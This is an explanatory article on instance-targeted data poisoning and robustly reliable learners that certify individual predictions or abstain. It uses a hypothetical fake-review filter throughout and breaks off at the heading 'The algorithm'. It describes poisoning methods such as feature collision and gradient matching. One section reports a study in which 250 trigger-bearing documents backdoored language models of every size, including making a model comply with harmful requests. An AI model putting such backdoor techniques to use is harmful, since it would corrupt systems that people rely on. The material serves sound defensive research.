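# Targeted data poisoning and learners that guarantee individual predictions or abstain

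## Background: learning from data that someone may have corrupted

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a training set to make the system trained on it make mistakes. The attacker can do this without access to the finished system, by influencing the examples it learns from, and many systems learn from examples that strangers supply. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, name recommendation engines, fake-review detectors and spam filters, whose decisions can cost or earn somebody money.

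A hypothetical shopping site filters out fake reviews and retrains its filter every month on recent reviews that users have reported or vouched for. A manufacturer has paid for a glowing review of its new kettle and wants it to pass, so it opens a few accounts and vouches for some well-chosen fakes. The filter still works for nearly everything else, so an operator who checks its accuracy notices nothing. The manufacturer's motive is ordinary because, as Balcan and colleagues point out, a company that depends on a recommendation engine gains from a favourable verdict on its own product or from harm to a competitor's.

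The manufacturer's attack is an instance-targeted poisoning, meaning that it corrupts training data to cause an error on a particular test input that the attacker knows in advance. One defense is a learner that guarantees each prediction it can and otherwise abstains, either by giving no label or by giving one without a guarantee.

### The basic terms, on a very small filter

Suppose the filter looks only at how many reviews an account posted that day. Its *training set* consists of six labelled reviews. Those from accounts that posted 1, 2 and 4 reviews are labelled "genuine", and those from accounts that posted 9, 15 and 30 are labelled "fake".

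A *classifier* is a rule that gives every possible input a label, for instance "fake if the account posted more than 6 reviews". The *hypothesis class* is the set of classifiers that the learner assumes contains the true one. Here it contains the rule "fake if the account posted more than t reviews" for each whole number t. The *target function* is the true classifier, which labels every input correctly. In this example, it is the rule with t = 5, though nobody at the site knows this.

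In the *realizable case*, some classifier in the hypothesis class labels all clean data correctly. The small filter is an example, because its target function is one of the threshold rules. If an honest user posted twelve reviews in one day, no threshold would classify every user correctly, and the case would no longer be realizable.

*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) means choosing from the class a classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. On the six reviews, every threshold from 4 to 8 makes no mistakes, so ERM may return any of them.

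The *VC dimension*, written d, measures how flexible a class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Threshold rules can give a single account either label, but with two accounts, no threshold marks the quieter one as fake and the busier one as genuine, so d = 1. Straight lines that divide a plane have d = 3. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, describe an extreme case, a lookup table that stores the label of each training example, which fits any data but does not help label new inputs. A class that contains all such tables over an unlimited range of inputs has no finite VC dimension.

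### What the attacker is after

Some attackers only want to raise the filter's overall error rate. A rival of the shopping site could feed the filter false labels until it blocked so many honest customers that the operator switched it off. Barreno and colleagues describe the same tactic against intrusion detection systems, which sort network traffic into normal and hostile. An adversary who makes the detector reject enough legitimate connections may force the administrator to disable it.

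The kettle manufacturer cares about the prediction for one review, not the overall error rate, and it does not change the text of that review. Barreno and colleagues place attacks on a spectrum, from those that target a single point to those with a goal as loose as "any false negative". Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, distinguish targeted from non-targeted attacks by who knows the test input. In their setting, the adversary knows it and the learning algorithm does not. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) notes that in the non-targeted setting, the adversary does not know it either.

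A backdoor attack also has a step after training. The manufacturer would plant reviews that contain an odd phrase, the trigger, all labeled "genuine", so that the trained filter passes any review containing it. The manufacturer must then write the trigger into the review it wants to get through. Gao and colleagues therefore describe backdoors as poisoning combined with an attack at test time, and they study only attacks on training.

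High average accuracy is no evidence that a learner is right about a targeted input. If the filter judges 10,000 reviews and gets only the kettle review wrong, its accuracy is 99.99 percent, but the manufacturer still gets the result it wanted. The share of inputs at risk can also be far larger than the error rate, because the attacker may choose a different corruption for each target. Suppose there are fifty ways to corrupt the training set, and each makes the filter misjudge a different 1 percent of reviews, with no overlap. The filter judges 99 percent of reviews correctly whichever corruption the attacker uses. Half of all reviews are still at risk, because the attacker can pick the corruption that makes the filter misjudge the target review.

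In experiments on real data sets, Gao and colleagues found that methods with high standard accuracy, such as convolutional neural networks, were more vulnerable to targeted poisoning, so a more accurate model may be the worse choice. They suggest this may be because complex models fit their training data more closely, which makes them easier to mislead at a specific point.

The operator cannot concentrate the defence on the targeted input, because nothing in the data identifies it. The learner therefore has to treat every input as though the attacker had used the whole *corruption budget* against it. This budget is the maximum number of training examples that the attacker can corrupt, given as a count b or as a fraction η of the training set. Having a million reviews to judge does not make any one of them safer, because the attacker can use the whole budget against a single review.

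### Learning from corrupted data

Theorists first studied attackers who try to raise a learner's average error. This work builds on Leslie Valiant's 1984 model, in which a learner must be "probably approximately correct" (PAC): with high probability over the draw of the training set, its classifier must make few errors on fresh inputs from the same source. All training examples in that model are uncorrupted. In 1985 Valiant added malicious errors. Each time the learner requests an example, there is a fixed probability that an adversary chooses it arbitrarily. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the target function and the learner's internal state.

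Adversarial noise is much harsher than random noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) separates adversarial models from benign ones, in which the noise affects all examples in the same way. In the standard benign model, each label flips independently with some probability below one half, and researchers know how to adapt many efficient learning algorithms to handle this noise. Correct labels still outnumber false ones, on average, at every input, whereas an adversary can concentrate false labels where they do the most damage.

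In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li gave a limit on how much corruption a learner can tolerate. For almost any class, a learner that outputs a fixed classifier can reach error ε only if the rate of malicious errors is below ε/(1 + ε), regardless of the algorithm or the number of examples. For 90 percent accuracy, the rate must be below about 9 percent.

The proof constructs two possible target functions that lead to identical corrupted data. In a simplified version, two rules differ on one kind of review, which makes up a share p of all reviews. The adversary controls a fraction η of the examples and makes all of them reviews of that kind with the wrong label. Correctly labelled examples of that kind arrive at rate (1 − η)p and wrongly labelled ones at rate η. When these rates are equal, the learner receives the same mixture whichever rule is true, so any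 fixed answer is wrong under one of the two rules and has an error of p under that rule. The rates are equal at p = η/(1 − η), which is the same limit rearranged.

In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999) strengthened the adversary by letting it see the whole honest sample before choosing which examples to remove and what to replace them with. In the argument above, the adversary can now take a kind of review that makes up a share 2η of the data and relabel half of its appearances, which again leaves the two labels in balance. This raises the unavoidable error for a fixed classifier to 2η. If the adversary controls 4 percent of the data, the limit is about 4.2 percent under malicious errors and 8 percent under nasty noise. Bshouty and colleagues also showed that, for any class of finite VC dimension, learners can get arbitrarily close to the 2η limit with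 a polynomial number of examples, although the algorithm may be slow.

A bound on the error rate limits how many inputs the learner may get wrong, but not which ones. The kettle manufacturer needs only one particular review to be among the 8 percent that the learner may get wrong, and it has some influence over which reviews those are. Balcan and colleagues credit Barreno and colleagues with the first treatment of this targeted case, in 2006. The 2006 paper was mainly a taxonomy, which sorted attacks by whether they alter training or only probe the finished system, by how specific the target is, and by whether the attacker wants hostile inputs to pass or the whole system to become unusable. Barreno and colleagues also proposed defences, including a penalty on complicated classifiers and some randomness in where the boundary between the labels falls, but they called this part of the paper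 speculative and proved no guarantee for any single prediction. A later paper by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues used the taxonomy to guide attacks on SpamBayes, a popular statistical spam filter.

### Learners that may decline to answer

A separate line of work studied what a learner can guarantee if it is allowed to abstain. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, call a learner *reliable* if its output program answers "yes" only on positive instances, "no" only on negative ones, and "I don't know" otherwise. They point out that a program that always outputs "I don't know" never errs, so they also want the learner to be *useful*, meaning that with high probability its program answers "I don't know" on at most a small fraction of inputs.

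Their example is a simplified version of the American tax rule on who counts as a dependent. A taxpayer might have an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose ancestors in between have all died, but such cases are so rare that a learner may never get enough examples to classify them. Answering "I don't know" is then tolerable, and better than answering wrongly.

Rivest and Sloan make their learner reliable by having it keep a list of every candidate formula that fits the examples. Because the examples are uncorrupted, the correct formula is on the list. If all the formulas agree on an input, their answer must be correct; otherwise the learner abstains. Rivest and Sloan needed this certainty because their learner acquires a complicated concept in stages, each built on the results of earlier ones, so a mistake could carry forward. To prevent this, the learner discards at every stage the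 examples on which its earlier formulas disagree.

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) developed the idea of agreement into a general theory for the realizable case. Most earlier classifiers with a reject option abstained when a confidence score was low. El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner instead labels an input only if every classifier in the hypothesis class that fits the whole training set gives it the same label. The inputs on which all classifiers in a set agree are called the set's *agreement region*.

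In the small review filter, the thresholds that fit all six examples are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. All five classify an account with 3 reviews as genuine and an account with 12 as fake, so the learner answers both. For an account with 6 reviews, thresholds 4 and 5 give "fake" while 6, 7 and 8 give "genuine", so the learner abstains. The learner does not need to identify the target function (t = 5) to answer correctly. That function is one of the five, so any answer on which all five agree is correct.

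Listing every consistent classifier is impossible for most classes, but El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner doesn't need to. It adds the new input to the training set with one label, checks whether any classifier in the class fits all the data, and then repeats the check with the other label. If both labels allow a perfect fit, the learner abstains, and if only one does, it predicts that label. For linear classifiers, which split the inputs with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, each check is a standard test of whether such a line can separate two sets of points, and it can be done quickly.

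No learner that is guaranteed never to err can answer more inputs than this one, because where two consistent classifiers disagree, either could be the target function, and the training data cannot settle which. A learner's *coverage* is the share of test inputs that it answers with the required guarantee. For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the share left unanswered shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. But that share may also grow in proportion to the number of classifiers in the class, whereas the usual bound on the error of a learner that always answers grows only with the logarithm of that number. For a class of 1,000 classifiers, these factors are 1,000 and about 7. The difference arises because a single consistent classifier that disagrees with the others is enough to prevent an answer, and each classifier may disagree on different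 inputs.

For infinite classes, coverage may be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution of inputs on which any learner of linear classifiers that must have zero error has to abstain everywhere. But if the inputs come from a finite mixture of Gaussians (bell-shaped clouds of points) with a fixed number of features, coverage approaches 100 percent as the training set grows. A learner for a class as flexible as the set of all lookup tables must keep abstaining on any distribution that keeps producing new inputs, because either label for a new input fits the data perfectly. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, raise the same difficulty for learners that must also withstand poisoning.

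Certainty by agreement depends on clean data. If someone changes one label in the small training set, so that the review from the account with 9 reviews counts as genuine, the thresholds from 9 to 14 fit all six examples perfectly and the data show no sign of the change. These thresholds all mark an account with 7 reviews as genuine, although it is fake under the true rule. The learner abstained on that account when the data were clean, but now it gives the wrong answer with complete certainty. If the kettle review came from that account, it would pass. Balcan and colleagues set out to restore the guarantee under such attacks, and they describe their robustly reliable learner as a broad generalisation of the models of Rivest and Sloan and of El-Yaniv and Wiener to poisoned data.

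## Stating the threat: what the attacker can change and what attacks have achieved

Every guarantee against poisoning assumes something about the attacker. Before the shopping site can promise anything about its filter, it has to state how the kettle manufacturer could change the training set, how many examples the manufacturer could affect, and how much the manufacturer knows about the learner.

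### Adding, removing, relabelling and replacing

Gao and colleagues sort attackers by the changes they can make. An attacker with a corruption budget of b may be able to add up to b examples, remove up to b, relabel up to b, or replace up to b with arbitrary ones. Another kind may both remove up to b and add up to b. The manufacturer adds examples when it vouches for planted fakes, removes them when it deletes reviews it posted earlier, and relabels them when it reports a rival's honest review as fake. Replacement includes relabelling, because the attacker can swap an example for the same input with the other label. Replacement is also the instance-targeted form of the nasty noise that Bshouty and colleagues studied.

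The small filter shows how much the choice matters. Its training data has three genuine accounts, which posted 1, 2 and 4 reviews, and three fake ones, which posted 9, 15 and 30. Suppose the manufacturer's account posted 12, so that without an attack the filter correctly marks it as fake. The table gives the thresholds that ERM may return after different attacks.

| Attack | Thresholds ERM may return | Label for the account with 12 reviews |
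|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 8 | Fake |
| Remove the account with 9 | 4 to 14 | Either |
| Relabel the account with 9 as genuine | 9 to 14 | Either |
| Add one account with 12, labelled genuine | 4 to 8, or 12 to 14 | Either |
| Replace the account with 9 by one with 12, labelled genuine | 12 to 14 | Genuine, which is wrong |
| Add any number of correctly labelled accounts | Some or all of 4 to 8 | Fake |

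The manufacturer can force the error with one replacement or two additions. Removals can't force it because the remaining labels are all correct, so the true threshold of 5 still makes no mistakes. After removals, the learner errs only if it chooses badly among thresholds that fit equally well. Correctly labelled additions can only narrow that choice, and they have no effect on this account.

### Random and chosen corruption

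In the malicious noise model of Valiant and of Kearns and Li, the adversary replaces randomly chosen honest examples. If the manufacturer replaces one random example of the six in the small training set, it can force the error only when that example is the account with 9 reviews, which happens one time in six. Otherwise that account stays in the data and contradicts every threshold that would let the manufacturer through, so the manufacturer can get at best a tie.

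*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) summarises work that shows the same contrast for attackers who may only swap in other correctly labelled examples. In one model, called p-tampering, the attacker can replace each training example with probability p, independently of the others. An attacker who chooses which examples to replace is much stronger. It can raise the chance of an error on a particular input from almost any starting value to nearly 1 by replacing about √m of the m examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million examples, √m is a thousand, or 0.1 percent. An operator should therefore assume random corruption only where it makes the random choice itself, for instance by drawing reviews at random for its own staff to label.

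### What the attacker knows

Many learners make random choices during training, and Gao and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see those choices from attackers who cannot. Suppose a learner has 1,000,000 examples and trains on only 100 of them, picked at random. An attacker who replaces 100 examples without seeing the selection has at most a 1 percent chance of replacing any of the selected ones (100 × 100 / 1,000,000), while an attacker who sees the selection can replace all of them. Gao and colleagues assume by default that the attacker sees the random choices. This is the safer assumption, because a guarantee that relies on keeping those choices secret fails if they leak.

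All these decisions enter the definition of risk at the same point. Write A_b(S) for the set of all training sets that the attacker can make from the clean set S, and L(S′)(x) for the label that the learner gives to input x after training on S′. The targeted poisoning risk, for a random input x with correct label y, is

Pr [ L(S′)(x) ≠ y for some S′ in A_b(S) ].

Here the attacker picks S′ after seeing x. A bound on the average error under poisoning instead uses one S′ for all inputs and limits the maximum of Pr [ L(S′)(x) ≠ y ] over S′ in A_b(S). In the earlier example of fifty possible corruptions, the largest average error is 1 percent, but the targeted risk is 50 percent.

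### Why a few examples can move one prediction

A nearest-neighbour learner gives each input the majority label among the K training examples most similar to it. Suppose K is 9, and seven of the kettle review's neighbours are labelled "fake" and two "genuine". If the manufacturer replaces three of the seven with similar reviews labelled "genuine", the vote becomes five to four and the learner labels the kettle review "genuine". Gao and colleagues prove that, in general, the number of replacements needed to overturn a correct prediction is half the winning label's lead, rounded up. This number doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so three replacements are enough whether the site has a thousand reviews or a million, provided the lead among the nine is the same.

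Neural networks have no explicit list of neighbours, but a similar effect can occur inside them. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation, and its last layer draws a boundary between classes in the space of those representations. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, exploited this with an attack called feature collision. The attacker alters a training image too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to move its representation close to that of the target image. When the network trains on the altered image under its original label, the boundary shifts to put that image on the side its label requires, and the nearby target ends up on the same side. The target is not in the training set, so its own correct label does not counteract the shift.

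*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) illustrates the attack with an example in which altered frog images surround a photograph of an airplane in the representation space. Reviewing the labels does not stop the attack, because anyone who checked the altered images would confirm that they show frogs.

Feature collision suits a network whose representation stays fixed while only the last layer learns. A network trained from scratch forms its representation during training, so the attacker cannot rely on one measured beforehand. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that it is generally hard to work out which poisoned data will make the finished model misjudge the target, because the data affect that model only through the whole training process. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) introduced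 gradient matching, which replaces this problem with an easier one. The attacker looks for slight alterations that make the poisoned images push the model, during training, in roughly the direction that learning the wrong label for the target would.

### Experiments on nearest neighbours and small networks

Gao and colleagues measured instance-targeted poisoning on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. For nearest neighbours, they used the rule about the lead to compute exactly how many changes each prediction would withstand. That number grew almost linearly with K when the attacker could replace or add examples. Attackers who could only remove examples needed many more changes, probably because the next most similar image takes the place of a removed one and often has the same label. With a large K, the learner still labelled about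 80 percent of the test images correctly when the attacker could replace 100 training images (0.17 percent) separately for each test image. A large K also slightly lowered accuracy on clean data.

For other models, nobody knows an efficient way to find the best attack. Gao and colleagues used a simple attack, adding b copies of the test image under the label that the model ranked second. They tried it on logistic regression, a two-layer perceptron (a basic neural network), a two-layer convolutional network and AlexNet, a larger convolutional network. Nearest neighbours with a large K resisted the attack better than the neural networks, which were more accurate on clean data. Dropout and a penalty on large weights, two common ways to reduce overfitting, improved accuracy on clean data but made the network perform worse under attack.

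The figures for nearest neighbours are exact, but those for the other models show only what one crude attack can do. A better attack could do more damage, so a model that withstands this one may still be vulnerable. The crude attack also plants false labels that a careful person would notice.

### Easy and hard targets

Xu and colleagues studied attacks in which every planted label looks correct. Their attacker knows the clean training data, the type of network and the training procedure, and may alter a small share of the training images imperceptibly. The attack succeeds only if the model gives the target one particular wrong label. The main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and a budget of η = 1 percent, or 500 images.

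Xu and colleagues first tested gradient matching on 100 photographs of airplanes, trying to make the model misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes. They ran eight trials for every combination of photograph and class. The attack succeeded in 79 percent of all trials, but its success rate varied widely between combinations. It succeeded in all eight trials for 59 percent of combinations, and in fewer than 40 percent of trials for 17 percent of combinations.

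They then looked for a way to predict which targets are hard to attack without running an attack. They trained 100 clean models for 40 passes through the data and recorded how often the models labelled each test image correctly during training. Among airplanes, attacks succeeded 47 percent of the time on the 50 images labelled correctly most often, and 94 percent on the 50 labelled correctly least often. The final model's confidence could not replace this measure. In one comparison, attacks succeeded about twice as often on one group of targets as on another, even though average confidence in the correct label was slightly higher for the first group (99.99 percent versus 99.85 percent).

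The differences between targets were clearer at smaller budgets. With a budget of 1 percent, attacks on photographs of dogs succeeded 96 percent of the time for the harder group and 99 percent for the easier one. With 0.1 percent, or 50 images, the rates were 26 and 66 percent.

This record of past predictions is a rough guide at best. It separates the extremes on CIFAR-10, but on 200 randomly chosen images of one class its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14. It failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each. Gradient matching sometimes worked better there on the images that should have been harder. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models had not learned the classes well enough for the record to be informative.

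Xu and colleagues advise people who test attacks to report results on the hardest targets, and defenders to protect the easiest ones first. A learner that offers guarantees cannot rely on this ranking by difficulty, since the kettle manufacturer chooses its target for commercial reasons, and almost half the attacks succeeded even on the hardest group of airplanes. Xu and colleagues also compute a lower bound on the budget needed to poison a given target, but this does not guarantee the prediction, because the bound applies only to attacks that lead the model to one particular set of parameters. Many other sets of parameters might misclassify the same target, and the attacker may be able to reach one of them with a smaller budget.

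### Two hundred and fifty documents

Large language models learn from far more text than anyone can check, much of it from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents to attack a larger model. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

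The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. They made up 0.0035 percent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They did not test whether backdoors planted before safety training survive it. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.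 They also tested only simple behaviours, and more complex ones may need more poisoned examples.

This backdoor attack did not target one input, so it does not show that 250 examples can change one chosen prediction about an unaltered input. The number needed probably stays constant because clean text does not contain the trigger, and more of it therefore gives the model no evidence against the planted behaviour. With the kettle review, however, the site collects more honest examples of similar reviews as it grows, and these count against the false label.

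The study is still a reason to state an attacker's budget as a number of documents instead of a percentage of the training text. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage, such as 0.1 percent. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length, more than 600 times the 250 that were enough. Planting 250 documents takes about the same effort whatever the size of the training set. An operator who thinks in percentages may miss this and conclude that a bigger training set is safer because 0.1 percent of it is harder to supply.

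A count b is the natural starting point when the attacker has limited resources, such as a manufacturer with a few dozen accounts. A fraction η fits better when the attacker's reach grows with the data, as when it controls a supplier that provides a tenth of every training set. An operator can convert one into the other for a particular training set (η = b/m), but has to redo the conversion when the set changes size. If the site keeps η at 1 percent, doubling its data doubles the number of corrupted examples it must withstand, perhaps for no reason, and halving its data halves that number, even though the manufacturer has as many accounts as before.

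### When every added label is correct

Correctly labelled additions could not change the small filter's prediction for an account inside the agreement region. Blum and colleagues asked how far this protection extends. In their setting, the attacker sees the training set and the target, and may add any number of examples, all labelled by the target function. They assume that some classifier in the class fits the clean data (the realizable case), because otherwise it is unclear what a correct label means.

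Such an attacker cannot raise the average error much, because ERM still returns a classifier that fits all the original examples, which keeps its error rate at roughly d/m or below, ignoring logarithmic factors. But the attacker can choose where those errors fall. Blum and colleagues show this with a class in which each classifier marks one interval between 0 and 1 as positive and the rest as negative. Suppose every true label is negative, and the learner always returns the longest interval that fits the data. To make it mislabel a target, the attacker adds correctly labelled negative examples everywhere except in the gap around the target, until that gap is the longest one left. When the inputs are spread continuously over the range, this attack works on almost every test input. If the learner instead returns the shortest interval that fits, only about 1/m of inputs are at risk. Both learners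 perform ERM on the same class, so a learner's vulnerability can depend on how it chooses among classifiers that fit the data equally well.

An attacker whose additions are all correctly labelled can make an ERM learner err only outside the agreement region of the classifiers that fit the clean data. If that region covers nearly everything, as it does for threshold rules given enough examples, this attacker can cause few errors in any ERM learner.

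Linear classifiers do not have this protection, even with only two features. Blum and colleagues prove that no learner can make the share of inputs at risk arbitrarily small for every distribution, however many examples it has. They sketch the idea with three features and points on a sphere, where the boundary of a linear classifier is a circle. All the honest examples lie on the true circle and are positive. To attack a target on that circle, the attacker picks another circle that touches the true one only at the target and adds points from it, correctly labeled as negative. The learner sees a positive circle and a negative circle that meet at the target. Since it cannot tell from the data which circle is the true one, any learner is wrong about the target half the time.

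Linear classifiers become learnable again if all inputs lie at least a minimum distance, or margin, from the true boundary, but in the worst case the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Support vector machines, a standard method that picks the boundary with the widest margin, can be vulnerable to a single correctly labelled example added to the training data. For one family of distributions with n features, Blum and colleagues show that keeping the share of inputs at risk below ε takes at least e^(n/128)/(768ε) examples. For ε = 1 percent, the minimum is about 800,000 examples with 2,000 features and about 2 billion with 3,000.

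Stronger guarantees are possible when the attacker can only add examples, and at most b of them. For any class of VC dimension d, a learner can train models on separate parts of the data and have them vote. This limits the share of inputs at risk to ε with about db/ε training examples, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For some classes, no learner can do much better. The same learner works when the added labels are false, so Blum and colleagues conclude that honest labels do not make the problem fundamentally easier in the worst case. Verifying labels may still protect a particular class, such as the threshold rules, but an operator should not assume a smaller b just because every label has been checked.

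Rearranged, the formula gives a share at risk of about db/m, so it matters whether the attacker controls a fixed number of examples or a fixed fraction of the data. If b stays fixed while the site collects twice as much data, the share at risk halves. If the attacker controls a fixed fraction η of the data, b equals ηm and the share at risk stays at about dη however much data the site collects.

### Setting a budget from where the data came from

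An operator cannot determine from any statistic of the training set how much of it an attacker could have corrupted, and has to estimate this from how the data was collected. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from earlier work by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a common training set for language models. Even 0.27 percent is about 1,700 times the share of the training data that 250 poisoned documents made up for the largest model in the backdoor study.

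Suppose the shopping site trains its filter on 100,000 labelled reviews from four sources. These numbers are invented, but an operator can reason the same way with real ones.

- *Staff labels.* The site draws 5,000 reviews at random from the million posted each month, and employees label them. The manufacturer can post reviews in the hope that the site draws them. If it posts 1,000, about 5 will land in the sample, and more than 15 will do so less than once in ten thousand months. The operator budgets 15. As long as the employees are honest and careful, these are correctly labelled additions.
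- *Verified buyers.* Another 35,000 labels come from customers who bought something, with at most two votes per account each month. Each account costs the manufacturer a purchase. The operator assumes that it would pay for 100 accounts, which gives 200 examples.
- *Open accounts.* Anyone with an email address can vote up to five times a month, and these votes supply 50,000 labels. The site's abuse team thinks it could miss up to 300 accounts under one owner, which gives 1,500 examples.
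- *A purchased collection.* A vendor sold the site 10,000 labelled reviews and will not say who labelled them. If the vendor is careless or dishonest, all 10,000 could be corrupt.

The operator adds up these figures because one manufacturer could use every route at once.

| Sources used | Training examples | Budget b | Fraction η |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 100,000 | 11,715 | 11.7% |
| Without the purchased collection | 90,000 | 1,715 | 1.9% |
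| Staff labels and verified buyers | 40,000 | 215 | 0.54% |
| Staff labels only | 5,000 | 15 | 0.3% |

The purchased collection supplies a tenth of the data but most of the attacker's budget. Under the nasty-noise limit of 2η, the unavoidable worst-case error of a fixed classifier is about 23 percent with the collection and about 4 percent without it. The operator should leave those reviews out unless it can find out who labelled them. Excluding the open accounts is a harder decision, because it cuts the budget by a factor of eight but also removes more than half of the remaining data. With fewer honest examples, the learner can usually guarantee fewer predictions.

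The operator can easily underestimate these counts. The operator must count training examples, not the attacker's actions, so a planted review that appears ten times in the training set uses up ten units of the budget. If the site trains on three months of votes, the manufacturer has had three months to use its accounts. Some sites process reviews in groups, for example by giving every review in a cluster the label of its most popular member. One planted vote can then change many labels, and the operator must count every changed label.

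The budget must also match the kind of change the guarantee covers. The manufacturer adds fake reviews and uses false reports to relabel other people's reviews, so the filter needs a guarantee against an attacker who can do both. A guarantee against b removals and b additions is enough, because each relabelling amounts to one removal and one addition. A method that counts each removal and each addition as one change needs a limit of 2b to cover b relabellings.

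A robustly reliable learner gives each prediction its own robustness level, so the operator can compare that level with several budgets after training instead of choosing one budget beforehand. Suppose the site trains without the purchased collection and the learner labels a review "genuine" with a robustness level of 800. That prediction is safe if the manufacturer can use only the staff sample and verified buyers, which together allow 215 corrupted examples, but not if the manufacturer also controls 300 open accounts. An operator who thinks the manufacturer might control that many accounts should have a person read the review.

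## Computing a guarantee that a prediction is correct

When the shopping site compares a robustness level of 800 with the manufacturer's budget, it needs that level to come from a *correctness certificate*, which guarantees that the prediction equals the true label, under stated assumptions. Many certificates against poisoning are weaker *stability certificates*, which guarantee only that an attacker within budget could not have changed the prediction. The prediction may still be wrong.

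### Stable predictions can be wrong

Balcan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a learner that ignores its training data and labels every input negative. No change to the data can affect its predictions, so each one receives a stability certificate for an unlimited budget. On the shopping site, this learner would label every review genuine. If 8 percent of reviews are fake, it would be right about the other 92 percent, but it would accept the manufacturer's kettle review even without an attack.

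In Gao and colleagues' definition, a certifying learner attaches a budget to each prediction, and that budget must hold whether or not the prediction is correct. They considered a weaker rule that would require the budget to hold only for correct predictions. Under that rule, a learner that already resists attacks on most inputs could attach the same budget to every prediction, and certification would add nothing. They also note that a learner usually cannot be sure whether its prediction is correct.

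Gao and colleagues account for correctness with a separate score, the probability that a random input receives both the right label and a certificate for at least b changes. This score describes the learner as a whole. The filter that calls everything genuine scores 92 percent for every b, yet it gives the same output for fake and genuine reviews.

A stability certificate can show that a prediction is the same one the learner would have made from clean data. Suppose the site's learner labels a review "genuine" and certifies that replacing up to 800 of its training examples could not change that label. If the manufacturer replaced 500 examples, restoring the originals would also take 500 replacements, so the learner would have given the same label without the attack. The operator can conclude that the manufacturer did not cause the label, but not that the label is right, because a learner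 also makes mistakes on clean data.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* treats stability and error as separate problems. Its learner certifies that most predictions are stable against roughly the attacker's full budget. A bound on the overall error ensures that few predictions are wrong, but the operator still cannot tell whether the kettle review's label is one of them.

Stability certificates have the clear advantage of assuming nothing about the true rule. They are therefore available for neural networks, usually through a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. They also extend beyond classification. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) shows a language model's response whose opening tokens no attacker could alter by changing fewer than 250 training inputs, though those tokens could still be part of a false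 statement.

### The definition of a robustly reliable learner

As before, S is the clean training set of m examples and S′ is the one that the learner receives. For each input x, the learner outputs a label y and a robustness level η. Balcan and colleagues call it *robustly reliable* if the following holds for every x:

> If the target function belongs to the hypothesis class, and the attacker corrupted at most a fraction η of S to produce S′, then y is the true label of x.

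The guarantee rests on two assumptions, and the learner cannot confirm either from S′. The first is that the true rule is one of the rules the learner considers, which for the small review filter are the thresholds. The second is that the attacker corrupts no more of the data than the level η, though the learner does not need to know the attacker's actual budget. Blum and Saless restate this level as a count of corrupted examples, k = ηm. If either assumption fails, the label may still be right, but it is not guaranteed.

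Suppose the filter that calls every review genuine attaches a level of 0 or more to every answer. It is then robustly reliable only if every classifier in the hypothesis class also calls every review genuine. If one of them marked the kettle review as fake, that classifier could be the target function, and the filter would then be wrong about the review even when all the training data are clean.

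The definition does not require the clean data to be a random sample, and it has no "with high probability" clause. Random sampling matters when an operator wants to estimate in advance how many inputs will receive useful levels. Balcan and colleagues also define a weaker version, in which the guarantee may fail for some draws of the clean data, with total probability at most a small γ. For all other draws, it must hold for every input and every attack within the budget. They call a learner *strongly* robustly reliable if γ is zero for every distribution of inputs.

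El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied learners that answer more inputs by allowing a small rate of errors among their answers. Balcan and colleagues do not allow such errors, because they want guarantees for individual predictions under targeted attack.

A learner can satisfy the definition and still be useless. An attacker cannot corrupt a negative number of examples, so a negative level guarantees nothing, and a learner that gives every input a negative level is robustly reliable. Such a learner is the counterpart of Rivest and Sloan's program that always outputs "I don't know". A user should therefore choose a required level and count only the predictions that reach it.

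An attacker within budget cannot make the learner attach a high level to a false label, but it may be able to lower the level of a true one. A competitor could do this to an honest review of the kettle, so that the review falls below the site's required level and waits for a person to read it. The *robustly reliable region* for a level η contains the inputs that receive a level of at least η whatever an attacker with budget η does.

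### The algorithm

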